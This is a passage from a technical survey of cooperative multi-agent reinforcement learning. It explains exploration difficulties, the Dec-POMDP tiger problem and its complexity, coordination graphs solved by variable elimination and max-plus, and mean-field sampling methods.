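where $\delta$ is the difference between the best and second-best payoffs, and the best payoff is 1. If both agents always choose the same action as each other while exploring, the number of steps no longer grows with the number of joint actions. The proof uses a simple model of the payoffs instead of a full neural network. The shortcut also relies on knowing in advance that the best joint action is a matching one.

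Agents can also look for signs that they need to coordinate. In *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues give each agent several estimates of every action's value. These estimates tend to differ when an action's payoff depends heavily on what the other agents do, so the agents explore actions whose estimates are high but vary widely. Across 21 tasks with a shared reward, this improved the results of independent Q-learning by 60%.

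### When only one joint action pays

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical example of how extra agents weaken the learning signal. The example uses policy gradient learning, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of first estimating their values. After a trial, it makes rewarded actions more likely.

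Each of $N$ agents chooses 0 or 1, and at the start each has a 50% chance of choosing 1. The team receives 1 if everyone chooses 1, and nothing otherwise. Based on a single trial, the update for agent $i$ is

$$R\,(2a_i - 1)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $a_i$ is the agent's action. If everyone chose 1, every agent's update is +1, which is the right direction. In any other case $R$ is 0 and nothing changes. The chance that an update points the right way is therefore $0.5^N$, or one in four for two agents, one in 1,024 for ten and about one in a million for twenty.

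The agents learn nothing from most trials, but no update points the wrong way. Lowe and colleagues state the result for a slightly different game, in which the team is also rewarded if everyone chooses 0, but their proof covers only the version above. In the other version, the two rewarded outcomes would push equally hard in opposite directions, so at the starting point there would be no right direction on average.

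The result also depends on the 50% starting point and on using one trial per update. If each of ten agents already has a 90% chance of choosing 1, about 35% of trials succeed. Averaging each update over many trials also helps, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues collected 1,024 episodes before each update in their experiments. In this game, starting from 50%, a batch that size would contain at least one success 63% of the time for ten agents, but only 0.1% of the time for twenty.

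The agents in this game fail because they rarely find the optimum. The game has no safe action that they might settle for instead. A central controller that started by choosing joint actions at random would find the optimum just as rarely, but it could record the joint actions that failed and avoid repeating them.

Lowe and colleagues proposed giving each agent a critic that uses every agent's actions during training. They tested it on a task where agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. With three agents, the average distance from a landmark was 1.77, compared with 1.86 when each critic used only its own agent's information. With six agents, the distances were almost identical, at 3.345 and 3.350, though the new method still produced fewer collisions.

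### Central control against independent learning

In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?* (2025), de Kock, Pretorius and Shock tested whether a central controller fails as the number of joint actions grows. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They ran it both as a central controller and as independent learners, with tables and with neural networks.

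In the original climbing game, central PPO got past the inferior equilibrium and independent PPO did not. De Kock and colleagues then built two games that work with any number of agents and actions. The shadowed-equilibrium game keeps the trap from the climbing game, while the needle-in-a-haystack game tests whether agents can find a good joint action by exploring.

The games had two to seven agents with two to eight actions each, which gave between 4 and 2,097,152 joint actions. The training budgets were 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 million steps. As the budget grew, central PPO outperformed independent PPO and converged to the true optimum.

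These budgets are large compared with the number of joint actions in most of the games. Only the largest game has more than a million, and 200 million steps would be enough to try each of its joint actions about 95 times. So the experiment shows that central control can work when there are many trials per joint action, but not what happens when there are too few. Ten agents with eight actions each would have about 1.07 billion joint actions, over five times the largest budget.

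Having many trials per joint action doesn't guarantee success either. In Castellini and colleagues' six-agent game, a network with one output per joint action failed to learn the payoffs from 100,000 random trials, about 137 per joint action. A table would have needed only one trial of each, since the payoffs had no noise. They attribute the failure to the number of joint actions, but their very low learning rate probably contributed. A network that built its estimate from pairs of agents did identify the best joint action. Methods for StarCraft develop this approach further.

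In the needle-in-a-haystack game, independent learners explored about as well as the central controller. The joint action space grows in the same way as in the shadowed-equilibrium game, but the payoffs differ. The independent learners therefore probably struggled in the shadowed-equilibrium game because its payoffs penalize failed attempts to coordinate, not because there were too many joint actions. De Kock and colleagues don't give the payoffs for either game, so it is unclear how the penalty for a failed attempt changes as the team grows.

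They also compared the two methods on three sets of more complex tasks, training for 50 million steps:

| Tasks | What the agents do | Result for central PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Level-based foraging | Collect food, sometimes together | Competitive with independent PPO |
| RWARE | Move shelves in a warehouse, with rare rewards | Learned much less efficiently |
| SMAX | Fight battles modelled on the game StarCraft | Learned less efficiently and needed far more memory |

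De Kock and colleagues conclude that central control works only on a small scale, and they attribute its failures in RWARE and SMAX to larger action spaces. This explanation doesn't fit RWARE very well, because the central controller did worse there than in the foraging task, which has more joint actions. In the standard versions, a warehouse robot has five actions and a forager has six, so four robots have 625 joint actions and four foragers have 1,296. Rare rewards are a more likely reason for the failure in RWARE, since robots moving at random seldom complete a delivery.

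The evidence that growth itself hurts a central controller therefore comes mainly from SMAX. Its teams had five fighters with 10 or 11 actions each, which gives between 100,000 and 161,051 joint actions. If the last hidden layer of a network has 128 units, choosing among 161,051 joint actions takes about 20.6 million weights in the output layer alone, while an independent learner with 11 actions needs 1,408. The SMAX results still don't isolate the effect of growth on learning, because the paper has no test that changes the number of joint actions in SMAX while keeping the rest of the task the same.

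## Two agents with private observations: the tiger problem

The tiger problem has nine joint actions, as many as the two-player climbing game, and the agents know every payoff and probability before they start. Even so, exact solvers have optimized plans of at most twelve steps. The problem is hard because each agent has to act on what it has heard without knowing what the other has heard.

Ranjit Nair, Milind Tambe and colleagues introduced the problem in 2003, and *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes it in detail. Two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or the right, with an 85%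 chance of hearing it on the correct side. Their errors are independent, so they may hear different things. When either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are randomly placed behind the doors again and the problem continues.

Neither agent can see the other's actions or hear what the other hears. They don't observe the rewards either, so an agent that opens the tiger's door never finds out. When either agent opens a door, both hear random sounds, and an agent that was listening cannot tell that its sound was meaningless.

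The table gives the usual payoffs. The last column shows how often each outcome occurs in the final step of the best three-step plan.

| What the agents do | Team payoff | Chance in the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure's door | 20 | 52.2% |
| One opens the treasure's door, the other listens | 9 | 36.8% |
| Both listen | −2 | 6.5% |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 | 0.05% |
| They open different doors | −100 | 3.3% |
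| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 | 1.1% |

The agents do better if they open the same door, whether or not it is the right one. The reward for finding the treasure together is more than twice the reward for finding it alone, and the penalty for meeting the tiger together is about half as large as for meeting it alone.

With only two steps, the best plan is to listen twice, for a total reward of −4. If each agent instead listened once and then opened the door its sound suggested was safe, they would open different doors 25.5% of the time, and the average reward for the second step would be −12.2. With three steps, both agents listen twice, and each then opens a door only if its two sounds agreed. The average reward for the last step is 9.19, and listening twice subtracts 4, which leaves 5.19. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized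 POMDPs* (2014) gives the same optimal value for three steps, and 4.80 for four. The fourth step lowers the total because listening again subtracts 2 and the extra sound adds less than that to the expected reward.

### The general model

The tiger problem is an example of a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. This is the standard model of a team that shares a reward while each member sees only part of the situation. It consists of:

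- $n$ agents, each with a set of actions $\mathcal{A}_i$ and a set of possible observations $\mathcal{O}_i$
- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, with a probability $b^0(s)$ of starting in each
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$
- an observation function $O(o \mid a, s')$, the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation $o$, of which each sees only its own part
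- a reward function $R(s,a)$, shared by the whole team
- a horizon $h$, the number of steps

In the tiger problem, the state is the tiger's position and the observations are the two sounds. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and joint action, and not on anything earlier. The team looks for the joint policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_h\right]$$

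Here $r_t$ is the team's reward at step $t$, and the average covers every starting state and every way that chance can turn out.

The agents can work out this policy together beforehand. A prior agreement solves the narrow-aisle problem, where both robots only need to keep to the same side. But in the tiger problem, the best door depends on sounds the agents haven't heard yet when they agree.

### Counting the plans

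If the agents could see the state, each would need only one action for each state and step. An agent that hears sounds instead needs an action for every sequence of sounds it might have heard. Before the first step there is only one possibility, since it has heard nothing. There are two before the second step, four before the third and $2^{h-1}$ before the last. These add up to

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{h-1} = 2^h - 1$$

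Each of these histories can have any of three actions, so one agent has $3^{2^h-1}$ possible plans. The other agent has just as many, and any two can go together, so the number of joint plans is

$$\left(3^{2^h-1}\right)^2 = 3^{2(2^h-1)}$$

This gives 9 joint plans for one step, 729 for two, 4,782,969 for three and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four. The nine joint actions can form only 6,561 different sequences over four steps. There are far more plans than sequences because a plan also specifies what each agent would do after hearing things it might have heard but didn't.

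The count already excludes plans that involve randomness, because Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint plan involves none. It also leaves out each agent's own past actions, which an agent with a non-random plan can work out from the sounds it heard. If the plan had to list those actions too, it would need to cover 43 histories for three steps instead of 7.

For $n$ agents with $A$ actions and $O$ observations each, where $O$ is at least two, the number of joint plans is

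$$A^{\,n(O^h-1)/(O-1)}$$

The exponent in the number of joint policies grows linearly with the number of agents and exponentially with the number of steps. Adding a third agent to the four-step tiger problem would raise this number from 2 × 10¹⁴ to about 3 × 10²¹. Keeping two agents and adding a fifth step would raise it to about 4 × 10²⁹, although there would still be only nine joint actions.

### Why no algorithm is fast on every such problem

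A large number of plans doesn't prove that a problem is hard, since a clever method might find the best one without looking at most of the others. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, show that no method can do this quickly for every Dec-POMDP. (The date is that of an online copy. The journal version, with Robert Givan as a fourth author, appeared in 2002.)

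They ask whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected total reward over a given horizon reaches a given target. They prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents, as long as there are at least two. They assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states, and that each transition probability and reward takes a constant number of bits.

NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, even if finding one might take far longer. Here the proposed solution is a joint plan, which may be exponentially long. A problem is NEXP-complete if it is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

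Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size. The hardest problems in the class therefore have none either, and this doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues also expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time, but nobody has proved this.

Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can fill a huge grid so that all neighbours match. The environment picks two cells and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its cell. The team loses a point if the two tiles break a rule, for example if the cells are neighbours and the tiles don't match, or if both agents saw the same cell and named different tiles. Neither agent knows which cell the other saw, so they can be sure of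 avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the entire grid.

On a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment reveals the two cells bit by bit in just 40 steps. With ten tile types, the agents have at most 100 joint actions, but each agent's plan must cover more than a million cells.

The same result holds even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Bernstein and colleagues prove this for three or more agents by adding one that sees everything but has only one action, so it can't help the others or tell them anything.

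The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the tiger problem itself is hard. With only two states, the tiger problem meets the theorem's condition on the horizon only if the state also includes the current step number.

### Sharing every observation

If the agents can tell each other what they heard after every step, instantly and at no cost, a two-step plan earns 10.8 instead of losing 4. They both listen once and compare sounds. The sounds agree 74.5% of the time, and they are then correct 97% of the time, so opening the favoured door together earns 17.9 on average. If the sounds disagree, the agents listen again and lose 2. The total is

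$$-2 + 0.745 \times 17.9 + 0.255 \times (-2) = 10.8$$

If the two agents share all their observations, the team becomes one decision-maker with nine joint actions and four possible joint observations. The worst-case complexity of planning falls from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known exact methods may still take exponential time.

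A single decision-maker has more possible plans than two separate agents because it can respond to every combination of sounds. For three steps, it has $9^{21}$ plans, or about 10²⁰, while separate agents have fewer than five million joint plans. The single decision-maker doesn't have to search through all of its plans, though, because it can choose the best joint action for one history without considering what it would do after another. Separate agents can't do this, because an agent that has heard "left, left" must choose one action for all the things its partner might have heard, and the best choice depends on what the partner would do in each case.

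The single decision-maker also needs to remember only its belief, which is the current probability of each state, rather than the full history. In the tiger problem, the belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other since a door last opened. After nine rounds of listening, the agents could have heard any of 262,144 combinations of sounds, but these lead to only 19 different beliefs.

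The number of joint actions matters again because the decision-maker has to compare all of them for each belief. This is easy with two agents, which have nine joint actions, but ten agents with three actions each would have 59,049. The number of joint observations would also grow exponentially with the number of agents.

Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, solved the tiger problem exactly with no sharing, with sharing only under certain conditions, and with full sharing:

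| Steps | Joint plans without sharing | Best value, no sharing | Best value, some sharing | Best value, full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 10²⁴³ | 12.22 | 27.22 | 47.72 |
| 9 | about 10⁴⁸⁸ | 15.57 | 30.90 | 53.47 |
| 10 | about 10⁹⁷⁶ | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |

For ten steps, the solver needed 271 seconds without sharing and less than a second in each of the other cases. The general problem with partial sharing is still NEXP-complete, because it includes the case where the agents share nothing. Sharing also usually adds overhead, as measurements of teams of language-model agents show.

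### How far solvers have come

In 2007, exact solvers could barely solve the tiger problem for four steps. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) reports doing so in 72 seconds, while the only earlier method that could do it took a few hours. Other researchers reached five steps in 2009 and six in 2011. Koops, Jansen and colleagues set the record of twelve steps in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (2023), where their solver, RS-MAA*, took 762 seconds. In May 2026, Al-Husseini and colleagues still described RS-MAA* as the state of the art for exact solutions.

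RS-MAA* builds a plan one decision at a time, choosing an action for one agent after one history, so it never has more than three options at once. Earlier solvers of this type chose all the actions for a step together, which meant 81 options at the second step and 6,561 at the third. For each unfinished plan, RS-MAA* calculates an upper limit on the reward by assuming that the agents will share some of what they have heard. It then extends the plan with the highest limit. Once a finished plan has the highest limit, no other plan can earn more.

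The solver also merges histories when it can prove that the same action is best for all of them. In the tiger problem, for example, the order of some sounds doesn't matter. Without merging, RS-MAA* ran out of memory on the seven-step problem, which it otherwise solved in two seconds.

Another exact approach imagines a single planner who prepares the agents' instructions but never hears the sounds. Garrido-Merchán explains that the planner tracks an "occupancy state", the probability of every combination of true state and agents' histories. At each step, it chooses an action for every history each agent might have. The agents still don't need to communicate, but the planner has many more options than the agents have joint actions. At the fourth step of the tiger problem, each agent has eight possible histories, so the planner has $3^{16}$, or about 43 million, sets of instructions to choose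 from. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) identifies the size of this decision space as the main computational obstacle.

Approximate solvers can plan much further ahead. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, limit each agent's memory to its last three sounds, so each has at most eight histories to plan for at each step. Their best plans for the tiger problem earned 81.0 over 50 steps and 170.9 over 100 steps. The best known upper limits on the optimal values are 101.3 and 206.4, so these plans earn at least about 80% and 83% of the optimum. Better 50-step plans exist if the agents remember four sounds, but the solver could not find them because the search space was too large.

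Other approximate methods improve one agent's plan at a time while the other's stays fixed. If both agents start by always listening for three steps, the team's value is −6. The first agent can raise it to −0.28 by opening a door when its two sounds agree, and the second can then raise it to 5.19 by doing the same. That is the optimum, but in general the method guarantees only an equilibrium, such as the one worth 7 in the climbing game. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) adapts the method to large problems with deterministic dynamics.

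Many of the tasks used to test learning agents lack the difficulty of the tiger problem. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained agents with and without memory on 37 popular tasks, including cooperative cooking, the card game Hanabi and battles modelled on StarCraft. Only 43% of the tasks required memory for a high score. In the others, agents did about as well by reacting to what they could currently see, so they didn't need a plan for every possible history.

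## Agents that affect only a few others: networks of machines

Thirty agents can have a billion joint actions and still be easy to coordinate if each affects only a few others. Guestrin, Koller and Parr showed this for a computer network in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001).

Every machine in the network has its own agent. A machine is good, faulty or dead, and it is either idle, running a process or just finished with one, which makes nine states. A faulty machine works more slowly, and a machine that dies loses its process. A dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to become faulty and die. The team receives a reward of 1 whenever a process finishes successfully. At every step, each agent decides whether to reboot its machine. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses any process it is running.

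A network of $n$ machines has $9^n$ states and $2^n$ joint actions. With 30 machines, that is more than 10²⁸ states and about a billion joint actions. Unlike the agents in the tiger problem, these agents can observe the states that matter to them and exchange messages before they act.

### Writing the payoff as a sum

Suppose for now that the team makes a single decision. If agents interact only in pairs, the payoff of a joint action is a sum of small parts, which Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, write as

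$$u(a) = \sum_{i} f_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)\in E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

The first sum has one term for each agent, and the second has one for each pair in $E$, the set of pairs of agents whose actions affect each other's payoffs. A coordination graph shows each agent as a point and each of these pairs as a link. The graph for the robots delivering parcels in separate rooms has no links.

Ten agents in a chain have nine links. If each agent has five actions, nine tables of 25 entries, one per link, describe the payoffs of all 9,765,625 joint actions. For twenty agents, 19 tables with 475 entries in total cover about 95 trillion joint actions. The terms for single agents fit into the same tables.

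Knowing the tables doesn't immediately give the best joint action, because the best entries of two tables may require the same agent to do different things. In this example, four machines form a chain, and the lower-numbered machine's action comes first:

| Actions | Machines 1 and 2 | Machines 2 and 3 | Machines 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, wait | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait, reboot | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Reboot, wait | 5 | 4 | 2 |
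| Reboot, reboot | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The best entry in the first table is 6, which requires machine 2 to reboot, but the best entry in the second is 8, which requires it to wait.

### Eliminating one agent at a time

Guestrin and colleagues find the best joint action with variable elimination, a method already used for other problems. It proceeds along the chain, and at each step one agent computes its best reply to each action its remaining neighbour might take.

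1. If machine 2 waits, machine 1 should reboot, and their table gives 5. If machine 2 reboots, machine 1 should wait, which gives 6. Machine 2 needs only these two numbers, so machine 1 can drop out.
2. If machine 3 waits, machine 2 can wait for 5 + 1 = 6 or reboot for 6 + 4 = 10, so it should reboot. If machine 3 reboots, machine 2 can wait for 5 + 8 = 13 or reboot for 6 + 2 = 8, so it should wait. Machine 2 passes on 10 and 13.
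3. If machine 4 waits, machine 3 can wait for 10 + 3 = 13 or reboot for 13 + 2 = 15. If machine 4 reboots, machine 3 can wait for 10 + 7 = 17 or reboot for 13 + 1 = 14. Machine 3 passes on 15 and 17.
4. Machine 4 picks the larger number, 17, and reboots.

The machines then choose in reverse order. Machine 4 reboots, so machine 3 waits, machine 2 reboots and machine 1 waits. The total is 6 + 4 + 7 = 17, which is the team optimum even though it does not include the 8.

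In symbols, the first two steps are

$$e_1(a_2) = \max_{a_1} f_{12}(a_1,a_2) \qquad e_2(a_3) = \max_{a_2}\,[\,e_1(a_2) + f_{23}(a_2,a_3)\,]$$

This works because machine 1's action appears in only one table, so the team can choose it without looking at the others.

Four machines with two actions each have only 16 joint actions, so the method saves little. For ten agents with five actions each, it compares about 230 numbers instead of 9,765,625. An eleventh agent would add 25 comparisons but multiply the number of joint actions by five.

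The two-player climbing game is a coordination graph with a single link. Variable elimination finds its optimum of 11 immediately because it compares joint actions instead of averaging over what the partner might do. But the agents have to know the payoffs and either exchange messages or each run their own copy of the calculation, using the same payoff tables and breaking ties in the same way.

### Induced width

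In a ring, the first agent has two remaining neighbours when its turn comes, whereas each agent on a chain has only one. Its best action depends on what both neighbours do, so the team has to compare 5³ = 125 combinations instead of 25. The result is a table with an entry for each pair of the neighbours' actions, which links the two neighbours even if they didn't affect each other before. The remaining agents therefore form a ring with one fewer agent. A ring of ten agents takes about 1,000 comparisons in all.

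The induced width is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when its turn comes, counting the links added along the way. If the width is $w$, the largest step compares $A^{w+1}$ combinations, and all the steps together compare at most $n A^{w+1}$. The number of comparisons therefore grows exponentially with the width but only linearly with the number of agents. A chain of a thousand agents with five actions each takes about 25,000 comparisons.

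| Ten agents, five actions each | Induced width | Combinations in the largest step |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 0 | 5 |
| Chain | 1 | 25 |
| Star: one server, nine clients | 1 | 25 |
| Ring | 2 | 125 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 9 | 9,765,625 |

The width of 1 for the star assumes that the clients go first. If the server went first, it would have nine neighbours, and the first step would involve all 9,765,625 joint actions. Kok and Vlassis note that the order affects the running time but not the answer. Finding the fastest order is NP-complete, but starting with the agents that have the fewest neighbours usually works well.

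When every agent has a link to every other, no elimination order helps, because the first step of the search involves the whole team. Storing the payoffs is still easy, since the 45 tables have 1,125 entries in total. Finding the best joint action on an arbitrary graph is NP-hard, so no method, including variable elimination, can do it in polynomial time on every graph unless P equals NP.

The induced width can be large even when each agent has few neighbours. Suppose traffic lights form a 10 × 10 grid, and each affects only the lights next to it. No light has more than four neighbours, but the induced width is 10 because elimination adds links. With five actions per light, the largest step compares 5¹¹ (about 49 million) combinations of actions. On a 20 × 20 grid, it would compare about 5 × 10¹⁴.

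### Planning many steps ahead

The network problem goes on indefinitely, so the agents must also consider the future. This weakens the assumption that each machine matters only to its neighbours. A dead machine may bring down its neighbour, which may then bring down the next one, so the long-run value of a machine's condition can depend on the whole network.

Guestrin and colleagues therefore approximate the long-run value by a weighted sum of simple functions, each of which depends on one machine or on two neighbouring ones. Because a machine's next state depends only on its own state, its agent's action and its neighbours' states, the expected future value is also a sum of terms that each involve only a few machines, so the agents can use variable elimination to choose their actions at every step.

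The machines still need good weights. The standard method, linear programming, requires the value of each state to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted future value for every joint action. With 30 machines, this gives more than 10³⁷ conditions, one for each pair of state and joint action. All of them hold if the tightest one does, and finding the tightest means maximizing a sum of terms that each involve only a few machines. Variable elimination works here too, and it reduces the number of conditions to one that is exponential only in the induced width.

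In the experiments, the running time grew linearly with the number of agents for every type of network except a "ring of rings" with functions of two neighbouring machines, where the induced width was too large to get a result.

Guestrin and colleagues compared their plans with two earlier methods in which neighbouring agents share rewards or value estimates as they learn. On both types of network they tested, their plans had a clearly higher estimated value, even when the plans used only single-machine functions and the agents didn't communicate while acting. Adding functions of two neighbouring machines improved the plans further. The plans were also sensible. In a star network, for example, the agents rebooted a faulty server even if it was busy, but waited for a faulty client to finish its process or die before rebooting it.

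The planner had an advantage in this comparison because it had a full model of how machines fail, while the other methods had to learn from 10,000 rounds of experience. Linear programming also gives no general guarantee that a weighted sum of simple functions will be close to the true value.

### Passing messages on graphs with loops

When the induced width is too large, agents can use an approximate method called max-plus. Each agent repeatedly sends each neighbour a short list of numbers, one for each of the neighbour's actions. The message from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is

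$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i}\Big[f_i(a_i) + f_{ij}(a_i,a_j) + \sum_{k} \mu_{ki}(a_i)\Big]$$

where $k$ runs over all of $i$'s neighbours except $j$. It estimates how much payoff agent $i$'s side of the graph can contribute if $j$ takes action $a_j$. In the four-machine example, the message from machine 1 to machine 2 is the pair of numbers 5 and 6, as in variable elimination. In max-plus, though, messages travel in both directions along every link. Each agent then picks the action for which its own term plus all its incoming messages is highest.

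Computing a message between two agents with five actions each takes 25 comparisons, however many neighbours the sender has. If ten agents are all linked to one another, they send 90 messages per round, which takes 2,250 comparisons, while variable elimination would need more than 9 million.

On a graph without loops, the messages settle after a finite number of rounds and give the team optimum. On a graph with loops, an agent's message can travel round a loop and back to the agent, which treats it as new information. The values in the messages then grow, and the agents may keep switching between good and bad joint actions. Subtracting the average from each message stops the growth but doesn't guarantee that the messages will settle. Kok and Vlassis therefore also use an "anytime" version, which regularly calculates the payoff of the current joint action and keeps the best joint action found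 so far.

They tested both methods on 3,000 random graphs with 15 agents. With five actions per agent, there are about 30.5 billion joint actions. When agents had about five neighbours on average, variable elimination took 23.8 seconds and max-plus took about 0.01 seconds for 100 rounds. With ten actions per agent, the times were 340 seconds and 0.03 seconds. The 340 seconds is an underestimate because it leaves out the graphs on which variable elimination ran out of memory, including 466 of the 700 with more than four neighbours per agent. Variable elimination was faster on sparse graphs, with fewer than about 2.5 neighbours per agent.

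Max-plus almost matched the optimal payoff within a few rounds when agents had at most two neighbours on average. On denser graphs, the ordinary version did worse and often switched between good and bad joint actions, but the anytime version found near-optimal joint actions in every set of tests. The payoffs in these tests were random numbers, so the results are little evidence of how max-plus would do with payoffs that draw agents away from the best joint action, as in the climbing game.

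If the agents know the graph but not the tables, they can learn the tables from experience. In a chain with five actions per agent, each random joint action tests one entry in every table, so each entry comes up about once in 25 trials, however long the chain is. Kok and Vlassis developed several methods of this kind for problems with many steps. Their agents receive individual rewards that add up to the team's reward, which makes it easier to match a good result to the right table.

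### Many similar agents

Coordination graphs don't help when the payoff depends on everyone at once. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu (2024), in *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which several controllers send vehicles onto a main road. If $x$ is the total number of vehicles, the reward is

$$x\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers that determine how much traffic the road can take. Too few vehicles waste the road, and too many block it. This reward isn't a sum of terms for pairs of controllers. But if ten controllers each send between zero and four vehicles, their 9,765,625 joint actions produce only 41 different totals.

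Mean-field methods use this kind of simplification. If all agents are alike, the team only needs to know how many agents in each state take each action, not which ones. Suppose there are a thousand robots, each with two possible states and two possible actions, which makes four combinations per robot. There are about 10⁶⁰² ways to assign these combinations to individual robots, but only about 168 million different sets of counts.

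Anand and colleagues reduce this further by sampling. Their model has one global agent, such as a coordinator that decides which part of a damaged warehouse the robots may enter, and $n$ identical local agents. The reward is

$$G(s_0,a_0) + \frac{L(s_1,a_1,s_0) + \dots + L(s_n,a_n,s_0)}{n}$$

where $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the global agent's state and action, and $s_i$ and $a_i$ are those of local agent $i$. $G$ is the global agent's part of the reward, and $L$ is the part that each local agent contributes.

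The method trains a simulated team with only $k$ local agents. When the full team acts, the global agent observes $k$ randomly chosen local agents at each step and treats them as the whole team. Each local agent likewise observes the global agent and $k-1$ other randomly chosen local agents, then takes the action it would take in a team of that size. With $k = 20$, the method would have to consider only 1,771 sets of counts for the thousand robots above.

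Anand and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total reward falls short of the team optimum by at most order $1/\sqrt{k}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound doesn't depend on $n$, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. To halve the bound, the team has to sample four times as many agents.

The constants in the bound are large, however. Suppose local agents have two states and two actions, the global agent has two actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The total discounted reward is then at most 10. In a very large team, the bound drops below 10 only when $k$ reaches about 1,500, so it guarantees nothing for smaller samples. In the researchers' simulations, performance improved steadily as $k$ increased, but we can't use the theorem to predict how well a sample of 20 would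 do.

Sampling removes the exponential growth with team size, but the table still grows very quickly with the number of states and actions each local agent has. If the robots had ten states and five actions instead of two of each, a sample of 20 would have about 10¹⁷ possible sets of counts.

The proof relies on several assumptions about how the agents interact:

- All local agents have the same states and actions, and follow the same rules. They can be of different types if the type is part of an agent's state, but this makes the table larger.
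- A local agent's next state depends only on its own state and action and on the global agent's state, so local agents never affect one another directly.
- The global agent's next state depends only on its own state and action.
- The local part of the reward is an average of separate terms, one for each local agent. The road example, where the reward depends on the total in a more complicated way, doesn't fit this formula as it stands.

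Under these assumptions, the network is a star with the global agent at its centre. A star has an induced width of only 1, but the global agent's best action depends on the states of all the local agents. Sampling avoids the exponential growth in the number of these joint states as local agents are added.

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) removes the need for local agents to observe one another. The global agent still sees the states of $k$ local agents at each step, but a local agent sees only its own state and the global agent's. All the local agents share one policy. The method improves the global agent's policy while holding the local one fixed, then does the reverse, and accepts a change only if it raises the estimated reward by a large enough margin.

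With high probability, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$. The earlier method had an error of the same order relative to the team optimum. The new guarantee is weaker because an equilibrium can be much worse than the optimum, as in the climbing game. But the agents need much less communication, and the number of training samples no longer grows exponentially with the number of actions available to each local agent.

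Many real networks lie between a sparse graph and a crowd of interchangeable agents. A car, for example, is affected most by nearby traffic, but that may include hundreds of cars. In *Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Anand, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) let each agent sample others in proportion to how strongly they affect it, so a car would mostly sample cars nearby. The shortfall, measured against the best policy that uses weighted averages of all the other agents, is again of order one over the square root of the sample size. The method requires knowing or estimating how strongly each pair of agents interacts.

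### When the graph is unknown or changes

A missing link can make variable elimination give the wrong answer. If the team in the four-machine example overlooked the link between machines 1 and 2, machine 1's two actions would look equally good. Machines 2, 3 and 4 would still choose correctly, but if machine 1 happened to reboot, the payoff would drop from 17 to 11.

A team can look for links by changing two agents' actions separately and then together. If the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, the two agents affect each other's payoffs. Ten agents have 45 possible links. If each agent has five actions and there is no noise, the team can find all the links and fill in all the tables by testing 761 joint actions: one reference, 40 that change one agent's action and 720 that change two. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of agents, which is far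 slower than exponential growth.

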